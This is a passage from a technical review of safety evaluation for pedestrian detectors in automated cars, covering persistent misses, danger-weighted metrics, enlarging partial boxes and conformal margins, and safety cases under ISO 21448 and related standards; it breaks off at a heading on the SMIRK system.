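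Suppose instead that 8 of 100 pedestrians stand behind obstructions and the detector misses them in every image. It misses each of the other 92 at random in 2.2% of images. The average miss rate per image is still 10%, but the probability of missing a randomly chosen pedestrian ten times in a row is now about 8%. A pedestrian missed in one image has an 80% chance of being missed in the next.

Recorded drives contain misses that last this long. Kaul and colleagues describe a detector using lidar and cameras that failed to match a vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds, or about 160 images. The detector missed 44% of cars on average in this dataset. If its misses were independent, the probability of 160 in a row would be about 10⁻⁵⁷. Another vehicle ahead in the lane went undetected for 38 images, and one ghost lasted 19 seconds.

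These were 3D detectors, and a box counted as correct only if its centre was within 2 metres of the real object's centre. Some of the long misses may therefore have been slightly misplaced boxes. Even so, the errors clearly persisted from image to image.

A detector using a single camera can also lose a pedestrian shortly before a possible collision. *A Flow-based Credibility Metric for Safety-critical Pedestrian Detection* (Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues, 2024) describes one person whom the detector first found 2.5 seconds before a possible collision and lost about a quarter of a second later. The loss coincided with a sudden change in optical flow, the apparent movement of pixels between images, which can indicate that something has just hidden the person. Of the 142 pedestrian tracks in the paper's data, 17 included a complete miss or a badly placed box less than two seconds before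 a possible collision.

A monitor built on this signal measures the typical sideways movement of the pixels inside a person's box over the last few images and checks whether it changes steadily. If a box is missing, the monitor estimates its position from earlier boxes. With one setting, the monitor flagged at least 94% of the misses and at most 2% of the correct detections in the last two seconds before a possible collision.

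The monitor needs at least two boxes from the previous five images, so it can't help with a child the detector has never found. The tests compared missed pedestrians with detected ones, not with people who had left the picture, so the false alarm rate in traffic is still unknown.

The safety assessment should measure the share of people who go undetected long enough to be endangered. A tester could count everyone who comes within stopping distance and record each person's longest run of consecutive misses. Showing that fewer than one person in 1,000 goes undetected for a full second takes about 3,000 separate encounters without such a gap, regardless of how many images each encounter contains.

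### Measures that weigh errors by danger

Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025) combine accuracy and danger in one score from 0 to 1 in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, a study that dates from 2020. They predict where the car and every real object will move over a period slightly longer than the car's braking time. If the car would come too close to an object that the detector missed, they multiply the score for that image by a factor based on the likely injury: 0.9 for almost no effect, 0.75 for minor injuries, 0.5 for serious ones and 0 for a probable death.

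In one KITTI scene, a detector finds five of nine objects and outputs no false boxes. Precision is 100% and recall is 55.6%, but the safety score is 0 because one of the missed objects is a cyclist in danger of a fatal collision. The safety score can also rank detectors differently from mean average precision. On KITTI, Faster R-CNN had a higher mean average precision than YOLOv3 (0.64 against 0.51) but a slightly lower safety score (0.46 against 0.48).

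An assessor shouldn't take the score's verbal labels literally. A detector called RRC found only 14% of the objects on a simulated country road but scored 0.79, which counts as "very good". The printed formula gives at most 0.57 at that recall, so the software probably leaves harmless objects out of the count. Volk and colleagues didn't check the labels against real injuries, and a ghost in the car's path lowers the score no more than one beside the road. *EPSM* (2025) presents a later measure that adds lane detection, but warns that the measure can't guarantee a vehicle's safety.

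#### Distance and time to collision

In 2021, Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues found that IoU fell steadily as pedestrians got farther away, and proposed weighting pedestrians by distance (*From Evaluation to Verification*). Distance does not account for movement, so in 2022 they added a worst-case time to collision (*Towards Safety-Aware Pedestrian Detection in Autonomous Systems*). This is the earliest moment at which the pedestrian and the car could be in the same place, calculated from every position each could reach.

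This time has a blind spot when the car is moving slowly. The area it can reach is then small, so even someone right beside the bumper may seem safe, although the car could speed up. Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues (2024), in *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving*, therefore combine both quantities:

danger = (2 × time weight + distance weight) / 3

Each weight falls from 1 to 0 as the time or distance grows. In training, the result increases the loss for a poorly detected pedestrian. If the network gives a pedestrian in the greatest danger a score of 0.5, the loss for that pedestrian doubles.

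The critical zone in the test covered pedestrians less than 20 metres away and less than 1.7 seconds from a possible collision. Recall there rose from 91.8% to 95.0% for FCOS and from 88.1% to 90.6% for RetinaNet. But the zone contained only 159 pedestrians, so FCOS detected about five more people and RetinaNet about four more. For FCOS, weighing by distance alone gave the same 95.0%, so a team without speed data can start with distance. The method doesn't weigh ghosts, because their danger can't be calculated without a real position.

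#### Braking and steering effort

Kaul and colleagues use separate measures for misses and ghosts, which makes it easier to apply them to both automated driving and driver assistance. For a miss, they take the hardest braking the object would have required at any moment. For a ghost, they multiply the average braking by its duration. They also calculate the sideways acceleration needed to steer around the object. Avoiding one missed vehicle would have required either the maximum braking of 10 m/s² or only 0.5 m/s² of sideways acceleration, so a gentle lane change would have been enough if the next lane was free.

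The table gives their results for cars in nuScenes. A miss is critical if it requires braking of at least 4 m/s², and a ghost is critical if it reduces speed by at least 2.5 m/s.

| System | Critical misses | Critical ghosts |
|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT (lidar) | 696 | 4,816 |
| CenterPoint (lidar) | 764 | 3,468 |
| BEVFusion (lidar and camera) | 919 | 454 |

BEVFusion has by far the fewest critical ghosts but the most critical misses, so it looks best for driver assistance and worst for automated driving. That comparison isn't quite fair because all three systems used a confidence threshold of 0.1, which is stricter for some than for others.

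The counts of critical misses are also far too high because the filter that selects possible collisions ignores lanes. About 90% of the critical missed cars were outside the car's own path. A stricter filter, which follows one predicted path for each vehicle, cut the number of missed objects it counted from 12,446 to 303, but it could overlook collisions that depend on someone turning or speeding up. An assessor comparing two reports should therefore first check that both used the same filter.

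The speed losses are also running totals of calculated braking rather than real speeds. Because the recorded car never slowed down, the calculation kept adding braking, and the total for the worst ghost reached 200 metres per second, or 720 km/h.

*Risk Ranked Recall* (2021) reports recall separately for each level of collision risk, so good results for harmless objects can't obscure a miss in the most dangerous group. In *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, Philion, Kar and Fidler instead measure how much the detector's errors affect the driving task. In scenes where their measure disagreed with standard ones, people agreed with theirs 79% of the time.

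| Measure | What makes an error count more | How it treats ghosts |
|---|---|---|
| Feifel and colleagues | The missed person is clearly visible and at least 190 pixels high | Counts them separately from other false boxes |
| Volk and colleagues | Likely injury, short distance and late detection | Counts them like any other false box |
| Lyssenko and colleagues | Short time to collision and short distance | Doesn't weigh them by danger |
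| *Risk Ranked Recall* | High risk of collision | Leaves them out |
| Philion and colleagues | Large effect on driving | Includes them |
| Kaul and colleagues | Hard braking or steering | Has a separate measure for them |

For a pedestrian detector in an automated car, separate counts for each type of error are more useful than a single score. They should include pedestrians missed within stopping distance, with hidden pedestrians counted separately, and false detections in the car's path that last long enough to cause braking. Running the car's planner on the same recordings can then show which of these errors change what the car does.

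### Evidence from a crash

Volk and colleagues quote the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report on a fatal 2018 collision between a pedestrian and a test vehicle with an automated driving system. The software detected the pedestrian but classified the person first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle, and its predictions of the person's path varied.

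The quoted passage doesn't mention non-max suppression or duplicate or partial boxes, and one crash isn't enough to estimate how often each kind of error leads to a collision. The crash does show a gap in single-image tests, which would record each wrong label but not that the label kept changing. If a tracker handles each class separately, every change could start a new track and lose the record of the person's earlier movement.

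To find out whether NMS deleted a box before a crash, investigators need either the vehicle's record of the boxes from before NMS, or its stored images and exact software version so they can rerun the detector.

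## Enlarging boxes that cover only part of a pedestrian

The usual evaluation counts the courier's box at the crossing as correct, although a quarter of his width lies outside it. A box 100 pixels wide and 200 high, centred on him, would contain his whole body, but its IoU would be 9,600 / 20,000 = 0.48, so the evaluation would record a false box and a miss.

Because of cases like these, Cheng and colleagues define a detection as safe for a planner without a buffer if the predicted box contains the whole ground-truth box. They keep the definition informal and suggest that users add conditions for distance and partial occlusion.

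Checking only whether boxes contain pedestrians is not enough, because a box around the whole image contains everyone in it. An assessor therefore needs to measure both the share of pedestrians whose boxes contain them completely and how much larger the boxes are than necessary. Enlarging partial boxes can increase that share, but it also adds unnecessary area.

### Merging overlapping boxes

Cheng (2020), in *Safety-Aware Hardening of 3D Object Detection Neural Network Systems*, replaces NMS with non-max inclusion, which outputs a box large enough to contain all the overlapping candidates. The method was designed for PIXOR, a detector that finds vehicles in lidar data seen from above, and it runs only in a critical area near the car. It drops low-scoring boxes and sorts the rest as NMS does, then follows these steps:

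1. Take the highest-scoring box off the list and start a group with it.
2. Move every box that has a high IoU with it into the same group.
3. Output one box that contains the whole group.
4. Repeat until the list is empty.

The five boxes used earlier to explain NMS show the effect in a camera image. When the two pedestrians are 24 pixels apart, inclusion at an IoU of 0.5 merges A, C and E into a box from pixel 94 to 144, and B and D into one from pixel 120 to 164. These boxes are 50 and 44 pixels wide, while each pedestrian is 40 pixels wide.

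When the pedestrians are only 12 pixels apart, all five boxes form one group, and the output is a single box from 94 to 152. NMS would have output only A, leaving the last 12 pixels of the right pedestrian uncovered. Inclusion covers both people, but the planner receives one object instead of two, and the tracker has to start a new track if the pedestrians separate. Such merging is less of a problem in images taken from above, where the boxes of separate vehicles rarely overlap.

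Merging doesn't help if every candidate box for the courier is too far back, because the merged box will be too. Cheng therefore also changes the training so that the loss is zero when a box's position, size and angle are within a fixed tolerance of the label. A formula uses this tolerance to calculate how much to enlarge the box so that it is certain to contain the labelled vehicle. Non-max inclusion preserves this guarantee because every box above the confidence threshold ends up inside an output box. NMS could break it by deleting the box that contains the vehicle in favour of a higher-scoring one that doesn't. The guarantee applies only to labelled examples on which the loss has reached zero, not to new scenes.

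In a trial on KITTI, inclusion had to merge up to 20 boxes for one vehicle, and the result could be 60% wider and 30% longer than the highest-scoring box. The box for a car 1.8 metres wide would then be 2.9 metres wide, which is most of a traffic lane. The prototype widened the box by 10% and lengthened it by 5% in each step until it contained all the others. Five such steps make a box 61% wider and 28% longer, close to the reported figures. One dimension could grow just because the other had to, so a better implementation would probably enlarge the box less.

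Cheng treats false boxes as a performance problem in automated driving but a safety problem in emergency braking assistance. Non-max inclusion can produce oversized boxes, which can also cause needless braking, so it suits automated driving better than emergency braking assistance.

### Measuring the enlargement factor

Cheng and colleagues keep NMS and add a step after it that enlarges every remaining box. They take the enlargement factors from the training images:

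1. For each predicted box that leaves part of a labelled pedestrian outside, measure how much its width and height must grow, about its centre, to contain the label.
2. Find the largest width factor and the largest height factor in all the images.
3. On the road, multiply the width and height of every box by these two numbers.

In one illustration, three boxes need width factors of 1.9, 1.8 and 1.0 and height factors of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.0. The software then makes every box 1.9 times as wide and 1.2 times as high, including boxes that already fit.

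The courier's box is 60 pixels wide, so its sides are 30 pixels from its centre. His leading side is 45 pixels from that centre, so the width factor is 45 / 30 = 1.5. Because the centre stays fixed, covering the missing 15 pixels at his front also adds 15 pixels behind him.

The largest factor depends on a single box, so one wrong annotation can inflate it. Schuster and colleagues also consider using the average factor plus a margin. They measure only boxes whose IoU with the object is at least a chosen threshold α, because a box that barely touches the object could need a very large factor.

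### Proving an enlargement factor

Schuster and colleagues then show that the factor can be calculated without any measurements. If the IoU between the predicted box and the ground-truth box is at least α, the predicted box always contains the object after enlargement by

k = (2 − α) / α

The proof starts from the rectangle that the two boxes share:

1. The area the boxes cover together is at least as large as the ground-truth box. The shared rectangle therefore makes up at least α of the ground-truth box.
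2. The ground-truth box is at least as wide and as high as the shared rectangle. Its area is at most 1/α times as large, so neither its width nor its height can be more than 1/α times as large.
3. In the worst case, the shared rectangle has width x and touches one side of a ground-truth box of width x/α. It must then extend x/α − x further on the other side. Enlargement about the centre adds that distance on both sides, so the new width is x + 2(x/α − x), which is (2 − α)/α times x.
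4. The predicted box contains the shared rectangle, and still does after both grow by the same factor. The enlarged predicted box therefore contains the ground-truth box.

No smaller factor would work in every case. Suppose the courier's box has the right height but covers only the rear half of his width. The box is 30 pixels wide, has an IoU of 0.5, and must extend 30 pixels further forward. Enlarging it about its centre also adds 30 pixels at the rear, so it must be 90 pixels wide, and k is 3. At α = 0.8, k is 1.5.

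Solving the formula for α gives α = 2 / (1 + k). If a vehicle can tolerate boxes at most 20% larger, the proof requires an IoU of at least 0.91 for every pedestrian.

Most boxes need much less than the proven factor. A box that has the right size and is only shifted sideways needs a factor of (3 − IoU) / (1 + IoU). For the courier's actual box, with an IoU of 0.60, this gives the 1.5 measured earlier, while the proven factor is 2.33.

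#### Comparing measured and proven factors

Schuster and colleagues trained YOLOv5s on a set of 820 images from a driving simulator, 82 of which they kept for validation. They then measured the width factors for cars in the training data:

| IoU at least | Proven factor | Largest measured | Mean measured | Mean plus six standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19.00 | 4.40 | 1.08 | 2.14 |
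| 0.5 | 3.00 | 2.26 | 1.08 | 1.78 |
| 0.7 | 1.86 | 1.59 | 1.06 | 1.52 |
| 0.8 | 1.50 | 1.44 | 1.04 | 1.39 |
| 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.13 | 1.02 | 1.20 |

At α = 0.5, the typical car needed a box 8% wider, but the worst one needed a box 126% wider. Widening every box by a factor of 1.78, six standard deviations above the mean, would have left part of that car uncovered. The factor it needed was ten standard deviations above the mean, because most factors are close to 1 and a few are very large. Without knowing the shape of the distribution, one can conclude only that fewer than 2.8% of boxes need a factor above 1.78, if the measured mean and standard deviation are correct.

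These factors shouldn't be used for pedestrians. They come from the widths of simulated cars in the network's training images, and boxes usually fit less well in new images. A team that wants a measured factor should measure it on real pedestrians, in images that weren't used to train the network.

The proven factor doesn't depend on the data, but it is valid only if every detection has an IoU of at least α. Nobody can check this on the road. In testing, the assessor has to count as unprotected every pedestrian whose best box has an IoU below α, as well as those with no box.

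### Using the planner's buffer

Schuster and colleagues subtract the fixed buffer that the planner keeps around each box from the required factor:

remaining factor = max( k − 2X / W, 1 )

Here X is the buffer on each side and W is the object's maximum width, both in metres. For a pedestrian up to 0.8 metres wide, with a buffer of 0.5 metres on each side and α = 0.5, the remaining factor is 3 − 1.0 / 0.8 = 1.75.

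The buffer makes little difference for a car, which is the paper's own example. The largest car allowed in Germany measures 7.43 metres from corner to corner, so the same buffer lowers the factor only from 3 to 2.87.

The formula enlarges the pedestrian's box more than necessary. With an IoU of at least 0.5, the box covers at least half of the person's width, so at most 0.4 metres can be outside it. The 0.5-metre buffer would cover that without any enlargement. The formula gives 1.75 because it allows for a box that is already 0.8 metres wide and still needs a factor of 3, which would require a person 1.6 metres wide. Subtracting 2X / (αW) instead of 2X / W removes this excess and is still safe. This gives 3 − 1.0 / 0.4 = 0.5, which is below 1, so the box can stay as it is.

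But relying on the buffer in this way uses 0.4 of its 0.5 metres, leaving only 0.1 metres for the pedestrian's next step, inaccurate steering and errors in the estimated distance. If the developer has already counted the buffer as protection against those, it can't also compensate for partial boxes.

The width limit also needs checking, because an adult with outstretched arms can be about 1.7 metres wide. Using that width raises the result of the published formula to 2.41.

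### Limits and side effects

#### People without a box

Enlarging boxes can't help the child behind the van, because the detector produced no box for the child. Schuster and colleagues leave missed and ghost detections to future work.

Enlarging the kept box can, however, protect a neighbour whose box NMS has deleted. The couple's boxes are offset by as much as the courier's box was, so a factor of 1.5 is again just enough to cover both people. Whenever NMS deletes a box because its IoU with another exceeds 0.5, enlarging the kept box by a factor of 3 covers the deleted one. The planner still receives only one box for the two people, who may be at different distances or walk in different directions.

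#### Blocked road

Larger boxes also make the car react to people who aren't in its way. Suppose a pedestrian is waiting at the kerb, and the centre of their 0.7-metre-wide box is 1 metre from the car's lane. With a buffer of 0.5 metres, the area the planner avoids ends 15 centimetres short of the lane. If the software also enlarges the box by a factor of 1.75, that area extends 11 centimetres into the lane, so the car has to move over or slow down. Ghost detections beside the road grow too, and can start to affect how the car drives.

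#### Neighbours who now overlap

Enlarging boxes before NMS can make it delete the boxes of people who weren't at risk before, because enlarged boxes overlap more. Two equally wide boxes that just touch have an IoU of 0, but after enlargement by a factor of 3 their IoU is 0.5. Cheng and colleagues' method enlarges boxes after NMS. Likewise, a tracker that matches boxes by overlap should receive the original boxes, while the planner receives the enlarged ones.

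#### Distance along the road

Widening a box in an image doesn't correct a wrong distance, because the box has no depth. If the software places the courier 2 metres too far away, the car will still brake too late.

Making a box taller can introduce an error in the distance estimate. In the earlier example, software estimated distance from the lower edge of the box, using a camera 1.5 metres above the road. Tripling the height of a correct box around a person 1.7 metres tall moves its lower edge down by the person's whole height. If the person is 20 metres away, the software estimates 9.4 metres, and at 30 km/h the car brakes at 5.1 m/s² instead of 2.0 m/s². With a height factor of 1.2, the software estimates 18 metres and the car brakes at 2.2 m/s².

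This error is on the cautious side, but it makes the car brake hard for no reason. Using separate factors for width and height reduces it, as does taking the distance from lidar. Using the original lower edge for distance isn't enough, because that edge is too high when the box ends at the person's knees.

### Conformal margins

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing a margin so that a stated share of new boxes will contain their objects. It falls between the measured factor, which comes with no stated error rate, and the proven one, which has to cover the worst case. *Object Detection With Probabilistic Guarantees* (2022) applied it to pedestrian detection. Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*, used it for railway signals. Their simplest version works like this:

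1. Run the detector on labelled images that played no part in its training, and match its boxes to the real objects.
2. For each matched object, find the side of the box that falls furthest short, and record by how many pixels.
3. Sort the n recorded distances from smallest to largest. For an allowed error rate ε, select the one in position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.
4. Add this distance to all four sides of every new box.

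With 999 matched pedestrians and an allowed error rate of 1%, the margin is the 990th distance. In the papers, α is this error rate, not the IoU limit of Schuster and colleagues.

*Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes an alternative that calculates a separate margin for each side and allows each side a quarter of the error rate. This is more cautious than necessary. In the railway tests, boxes with separate margins contained 93% to 100% of the detected signals, although the target was 90%.

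#### Pixels or percentages

The margin can be a fixed number of pixels or a percentage of the box's size. According to Andéol and colleagues, a fixed number of pixels was preferred in the 2022 pedestrian study because a percentage makes the already large boxes around nearby people too large to be useful.

Enlarging every box by a fixed number of pixels has the opposite weakness, because the real-world margin is smallest for the people closest to the car. In the CityPersons images, 10 pixels correspond to about 9 centimetres at 22 metres but only 2 centimetres at 5 metres. Calculating separate margins for several distance ranges would avoid both problems.

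#### What the guarantee covers

The enlarged box contains a new object with a probability of at least 1 − ε, whatever detector is used. The main condition is exchangeability, which means that the new objects and those used to choose the margin must behave as if they had all been drawn from the same source in random order. A different city, camera or season can violate this condition. Successive video images can too, so the railway study left at least 5 seconds between the images it took from each video.

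The probability is an average over all objects and over all the sets of images that could have been used to choose the margin, so it may not hold for a particular image or kind of person. With a 10% error rate, the enlarged boxes could contain every adult in the open but fail to contain most people who are partly hidden. Calculating the margin separately for each class helps, and an assessor could do the same for each visibility group in the pedestrian test set.

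If each class has its own margin, a detector that misclassifies an object on the road may apply the wrong margin. In *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction*, Timans, Straehle and colleagues (2024) first produce a set of likely classes, then choose a box margin that accounts for all of them. Their guarantee therefore also covers mislabelled objects, such as a cyclist labelled as a pedestrian.

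The basic method covers only detected objects. Mukama (2024) states the same limit for a version with smaller boxes. A detector can therefore get small margins by detecting only easy objects. In the railway tests, YOLOv5m had the smallest margins for detected signals, partly because it output few boxes.

#### Including missed objects

Andéol and colleagues also calculated margins for whole images, to account for missed signals. The enlarged boxes in an image must together cover the real signals, including those without a box of their own. For two of the five detectors, no margin was large enough, because some images with signals had no boxes at all.

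Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) address this in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* by first lowering the confidence threshold until enough boxes remain on the labelled images, then calculating the margin. They tested the method on COCO, using 2,500 images to set the threshold and margins and another 2,500 to check them.

The table compares box sizes in the two studies at an error rate of 10%. The enlargement is the square root of the increase in area, so it is comparable to the factor k.

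| What the boxes must cover | Detector | Average enlargement |
|---|---|---|
| Each detected signal, completely | Five detectors | 1.33 to 1.96 |
| 90% of all signals completely, averaged over images | DiffusionDet | 2.49 to 3.22 |
| 90% of all signals completely, averaged over images | YOLOv5m, trained further on signals | 13.06 to 13.92 |
| 90% of the area of all signals, averaged over images | DiffusionDet | 1.56 to 1.57 |
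| 90% of all COCO objects completely, averaged over images | DETR | 1.32 |
| 90% of all COCO objects completely, averaged over images | YOLOv8x | 3.94 |

Boxes 13 times as wide and high as the originals are useless to a planner. They are this large because the enlarged box of a detected signal also has to reach signals that the detector missed.

Boxes can be much smaller if they only have to cover 90% of the area, but this is a weak guarantee for pedestrians. It would allow nine people to be fully covered and the tenth person to be completely outside every box. Andéol and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 study that some critical applications need the whole object to be covered.

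The COCO results, including the small enlargement for DETR, come from the best combination of settings for each measure, and those settings can make other results much worse. With error rates of 5% each for position and class, one way of matching boxes to objects gave an enlargement of 1.06, but the software had to list an average of 44 possible classes per object. Another gave about one class per object but an enlargement of 15. A compromise gave an enlargement of 1.40 and about nine classes.

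DETR also output many boxes, averaging 26 per image when it had to output at least as many boxes as there were real objects in nearly every image. The method controls only what the boxes leave uncovered, so it doesn't limit the number of false boxes. Annotation errors can also enlarge the boxes, because the margin has to cover incorrect labels as well as correct ones.

#### Error rates for pedestrians

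An error rate of 5% or 10% is too high for pedestrians close to a car, since the box would miss part of one in 20 or one in 10 detected pedestrians. A rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 matched pedestrians, and with exactly 999, the margin is the largest distance recorded.

When conformal prediction sets the margin to the largest shortfall among n pedestrians, it enlarges boxes as Cheng and colleagues do, except that it uses new images and comes with an error rate. The probability that the next pedestrian needs a larger margin is at most 1 / (n + 1). For the 348 nearby pedestrians in CityPersons, that would be about 0.3%, provided the detector found all of them and had not trained on their images. A few badly placed boxes would determine the margin at such low error rates, so the size of the enlarged boxes would still have to be measured.

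## Writing the safety argument

A safety argument, or safety case, connects evidence about a detector to a claim about the whole vehicle. For the car at the crossing, it must show why the car is acceptably safe despite the neighbour's deleted box, the courier's partial box and the child's missing box, or what else protects these people.

### What the standards require

ISO 26262, the established safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, covers malfunctions such as a broken chip or a programming error. NMS worked as designed when it deleted the neighbour's box, so the deletion was not a malfunction. Hazards of this kind fall under ISO 21448, which covers "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). It became a full standard in 2022, after a preliminary version in 2019.

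Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, explain the standard's chain of cause and effect. It closely resembles the chain of weakness, error and failure that Sämann and colleagues use, but has its own terms:

| Term in ISO 21448 | The couple | The child behind the van |
|---|---|---|
| Functional insufficiency | One suppression threshold of 0.5 for all scenes | A network that relies on legs to recognise people |
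| Triggering condition | Two people whose boxes have an IoU of 0.60 | A van that hides the legs |
| Output insufficiency | No box for the neighbour | No box for the child |
| Hazardous behaviour | The car drives into the neighbour's path | The car doesn't brake when the child steps out |

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) summarises the process as a loop, based on a draft of the standard. Developers first judge the possible harm of each hazard. If the harm is unacceptable, they look for the conditions that trigger the hazard, change the function where necessary and start again. They then test the system in scenarios known to be hazardous and search for hazardous scenarios that are not yet known. The 2022 edition also requires them to show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and to keep monitoring the vehicles on the road.

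ISO 21448 sets no maximum miss rate for a detector, so developers have to decide what evidence is enough. It also excludes deliberate attacks, so an argument about attacks on NMS belongs under the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance specific to AI in road vehicles, including how to set requirements for a trained network, manage its data and argue that it is safe. It is a "publicly available specification", which is less formal than a full ISO standard. UL 4600, whose third edition dates from March 2023, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case with claims, arguments and evidence, and lists topics the case must address, but it doesn't set a minimum performance for pedestrian detection. A safety argument should name the edition of each standard it follows, because the requirements change between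 editions.

### Lists of known weaknesses

Since the standards don't list every weakness of a neural network, researchers at Bosch have compiled their own catalogue. Willers and colleagues described nine "safety concerns" in 2020, together with measures against them. Abrecht and colleagues expanded the list to fourteen:

| Group | Safety concerns |
|---|---|
| Open world | Conditions of use that nobody can specify completely, data that cover too few of them, and changes over time |
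| Data | Test data that leak into development, poor labels, biases, and data unlike the sensor images on the road |
| Network | Side effects of training choices, unreliable uncertainty estimates, brittleness, and decisions that people can't follow |
| Evaluation | Gaps between what developers intend, specify and build, metrics that ignore safety, and unknown behaviour in rare cases |

The 2023 list of concerns leaves out the measures for addressing them, because one measure can address several concerns and one error can have several causes. For example, combining a camera with another sensor can compensate for brittleness and help estimate uncertainty.

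Neither list sorts errors by type of box, but most of the errors at the crossing have a plausible place:

| Error | Most relevant concerns | Possible measures |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted neighbour | Gap between intention and implementation | A different suppression rule, and tests on overlapping people |
| Duplicate box | Side effects of training choices | One-to-one training, and a count of duplicates at the vehicle's confidence threshold |
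| Partial box | Poor labels, metrics that ignore safety | Labels that contain the whole person, and enlarged boxes |
| Missed hidden person | Data that cover too few conditions, rare cases | More hidden people in training and tests, a second sensor, lower speed |
| Ghost detection | Brittleness, data unlike the road | More varied training images, and a second sensor |
| Late or flickering box | Brittleness, metrics that ignore safety | Timing tests, and a limit on consecutive misses |

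NMS deleting a neighbouring object's box is the failure that fits the fourteen concerns least well, because they are about networks and their data. Abrecht and colleagues mention NMS only as a step that uses confidence scores, which they warn aren't probabilities of being correct. An assessor who works through the list could therefore overlook the suppression threshold, and should add post-processing as a separate entry.

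### A proof about enlarged boxes

Cheng and colleagues tested whether an argument for enlarging boxes is logically complete. They first drew the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard kind of diagram that links a goal to the claims supporting it:

- **Goal G1:** In every image within the vehicle's conditions of use, the enlarged boxes cover the real pedestrians.
- **Premise E1:** The training data faithfully represent those conditions.
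- **Premise E2:** In every training image, the enlarged boxes cover the pedestrians' labels, meaning their ground-truth boxes.

Translating the diagram into logic showed that G1 did not follow, although the diagram looks convincing. This is because E2 is about labels and G1 is about real people. If an annotator's box for the courier stops at his wrist, the enlarged box can cover that label and still leave out his hand.

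They therefore added two premises:

- **Premise E3:** In every training image, the labels cover the real pedestrians.
- **Premise E4:** If A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C.

The proof now takes two steps. E2, E3 and E4 together imply that the enlarged boxes cover the real pedestrians in every training image. E1 extends this result to every image on the road. Cheng and colleagues checked both steps with PVS, a program for checking mathematical proofs. PVS verifies only that the goal follows from the premises, so developers still need evidence that the premises are true.

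#### Why confidence in the premises gives an upper bound

Some methods calculate confidence in a goal from confidence in its premises, often with Dempster-Shafer theory, a set of rules for combining uncertain evidence. Given full confidence in E1 and E2 in the original diagram, these methods would assign full confidence to G1, even though G1 doesn't follow without E3. Cheng and colleagues conclude that such a result is only an upper bound.

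If an assessor is 95% confident in E1 and 99% confident in E2, and the two are independent, the confidence that both are true is 94%. If the assessor should be only 90% confident in E3, the confidence in all three drops to 85%. Each overlooked premise would lower it further.

The bound applies to how strongly the argument supports G1, not to the probability that G1 is true, because the enlarged boxes might cover everyone even if some labels are too small.

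#### How strong the premise about training data is

In the formal version, E1 covers every possible check on the detector's output:

If B(F₁(DNN(d)), F₂(d)) is true for every training image d, it is true for every road image d.

DNN(d) is the detector's box for image d, F₁ is any change to that box, F₂ is any rule that assigns a box to an image, and B is any comparison of the two boxes. For the proof, F₁ enlarges the box, F₂ gives the real pedestrian's position and B checks whether one covers the other.

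Cheng and colleagues call this condition extremely strong and use it to keep the example simple. No real dataset could satisfy it literally. Let F₂ assign a small box to every training image and a large box to every other image, and let B check whether F₂'s box is small. The check succeeds for every training image, so by E1 it must also succeed for every road image, which is possible only if every road image is in the training set.

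A weaker E1 could cover only the check the proof needs, stating that if the enlarged boxes cover everyone in the training images, they cover everyone on the road. This is almost the goal, so nearly all the evidence would have to support this one premise. Results on new images are better evidence than a general claim that the training data are representative. Conformal margins, for example, support the more modest goal that the boxes cover all but a stated share of detected pedestrians.

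The argument also doesn't cover the child behind the van. In the PVS version, each image has exactly one predicted box and one real pedestrian, so it can't represent a missed pedestrian or two people together. If developers extend it to images with several people, one pedestrian in the training data without a box can make E2 false.

### Two fuller safety cases

*Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) derives requirements for the detector and its data from a requirement on the vehicle as a whole, that an automated car must stop at a British crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. Borg and colleagues adapted many of these requirements for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator and assists a human driver.

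| Requirement | Pedestrian crossing (2020) | SMIRK (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Detect people when the car is 50 metres from the crossing | Detect people within 80 metres, with a stricter look at those within 50 |
| Misses | At most 1 in 5 images of any person | At most 7% within 50 metres, and at most 1 in 5 images in 99% of five-image sequences |
| False boxes | No limit | At most 1 per 1,000 images |
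| Position | Within 50 centimetres | Within 50 centimetres |
| Labels | Contain the whole person and are at most 10% too large in either dimension | The same |

The label requirement in both cases corresponds to premise E3. Gauerhof and colleagues included it because a label that leaves out an arm could make a detector seem to meet the 50-centimetre limit when it doesn't. The courier's box would meet this limit, since it leaves out only about 16 centimetres of him. The limit is therefore safe only if the planner's buffer is large enough to cover an error of half a metre.

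#### The crossing

Gauerhof and colleagues base the distance of 50 metres on a car that travels at 60 km/h and slows by about 20 km/h per second when braking. They estimate that it needs around 50 metres to stop, but it stops in three seconds at an average speed of 30 km/h, so it needs only 25 metres. The error is on the safe side, because the extra 25 metres give the car 1.5 seconds to detect the pedestrian before it brakes, or let it brake more gently, at 2.8 m/s².

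JAAD, a public collection of driving videos, met only some of the requirements. The camera's resolution and position were suitable, but the videos came from North America and Eastern Europe and lacked some British types of crossing. They showed no fog and nobody running. Most pedestrians were much closer than 50 metres, and there was no record of how the labels had been checked.

A detector trained on JAAD had a log-average miss rate of 29.0% for pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall. For people 100 to 200 pixels tall, the rate rose from 8.0% when they were fully visible to 25.7% when they were more than 75% hidden. Gauerhof and colleagues couldn't test the limit of one miss in five images because they didn't have the software to run the detector on video as this test required.

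They conclude that a public dataset isn't enough for this safety case. Their requirements were still useful because they showed which data were missing. The case assumes that pedestrians cross only at the crossing, so it would also need a separate argument for the child behind the van.

#### SMIRK

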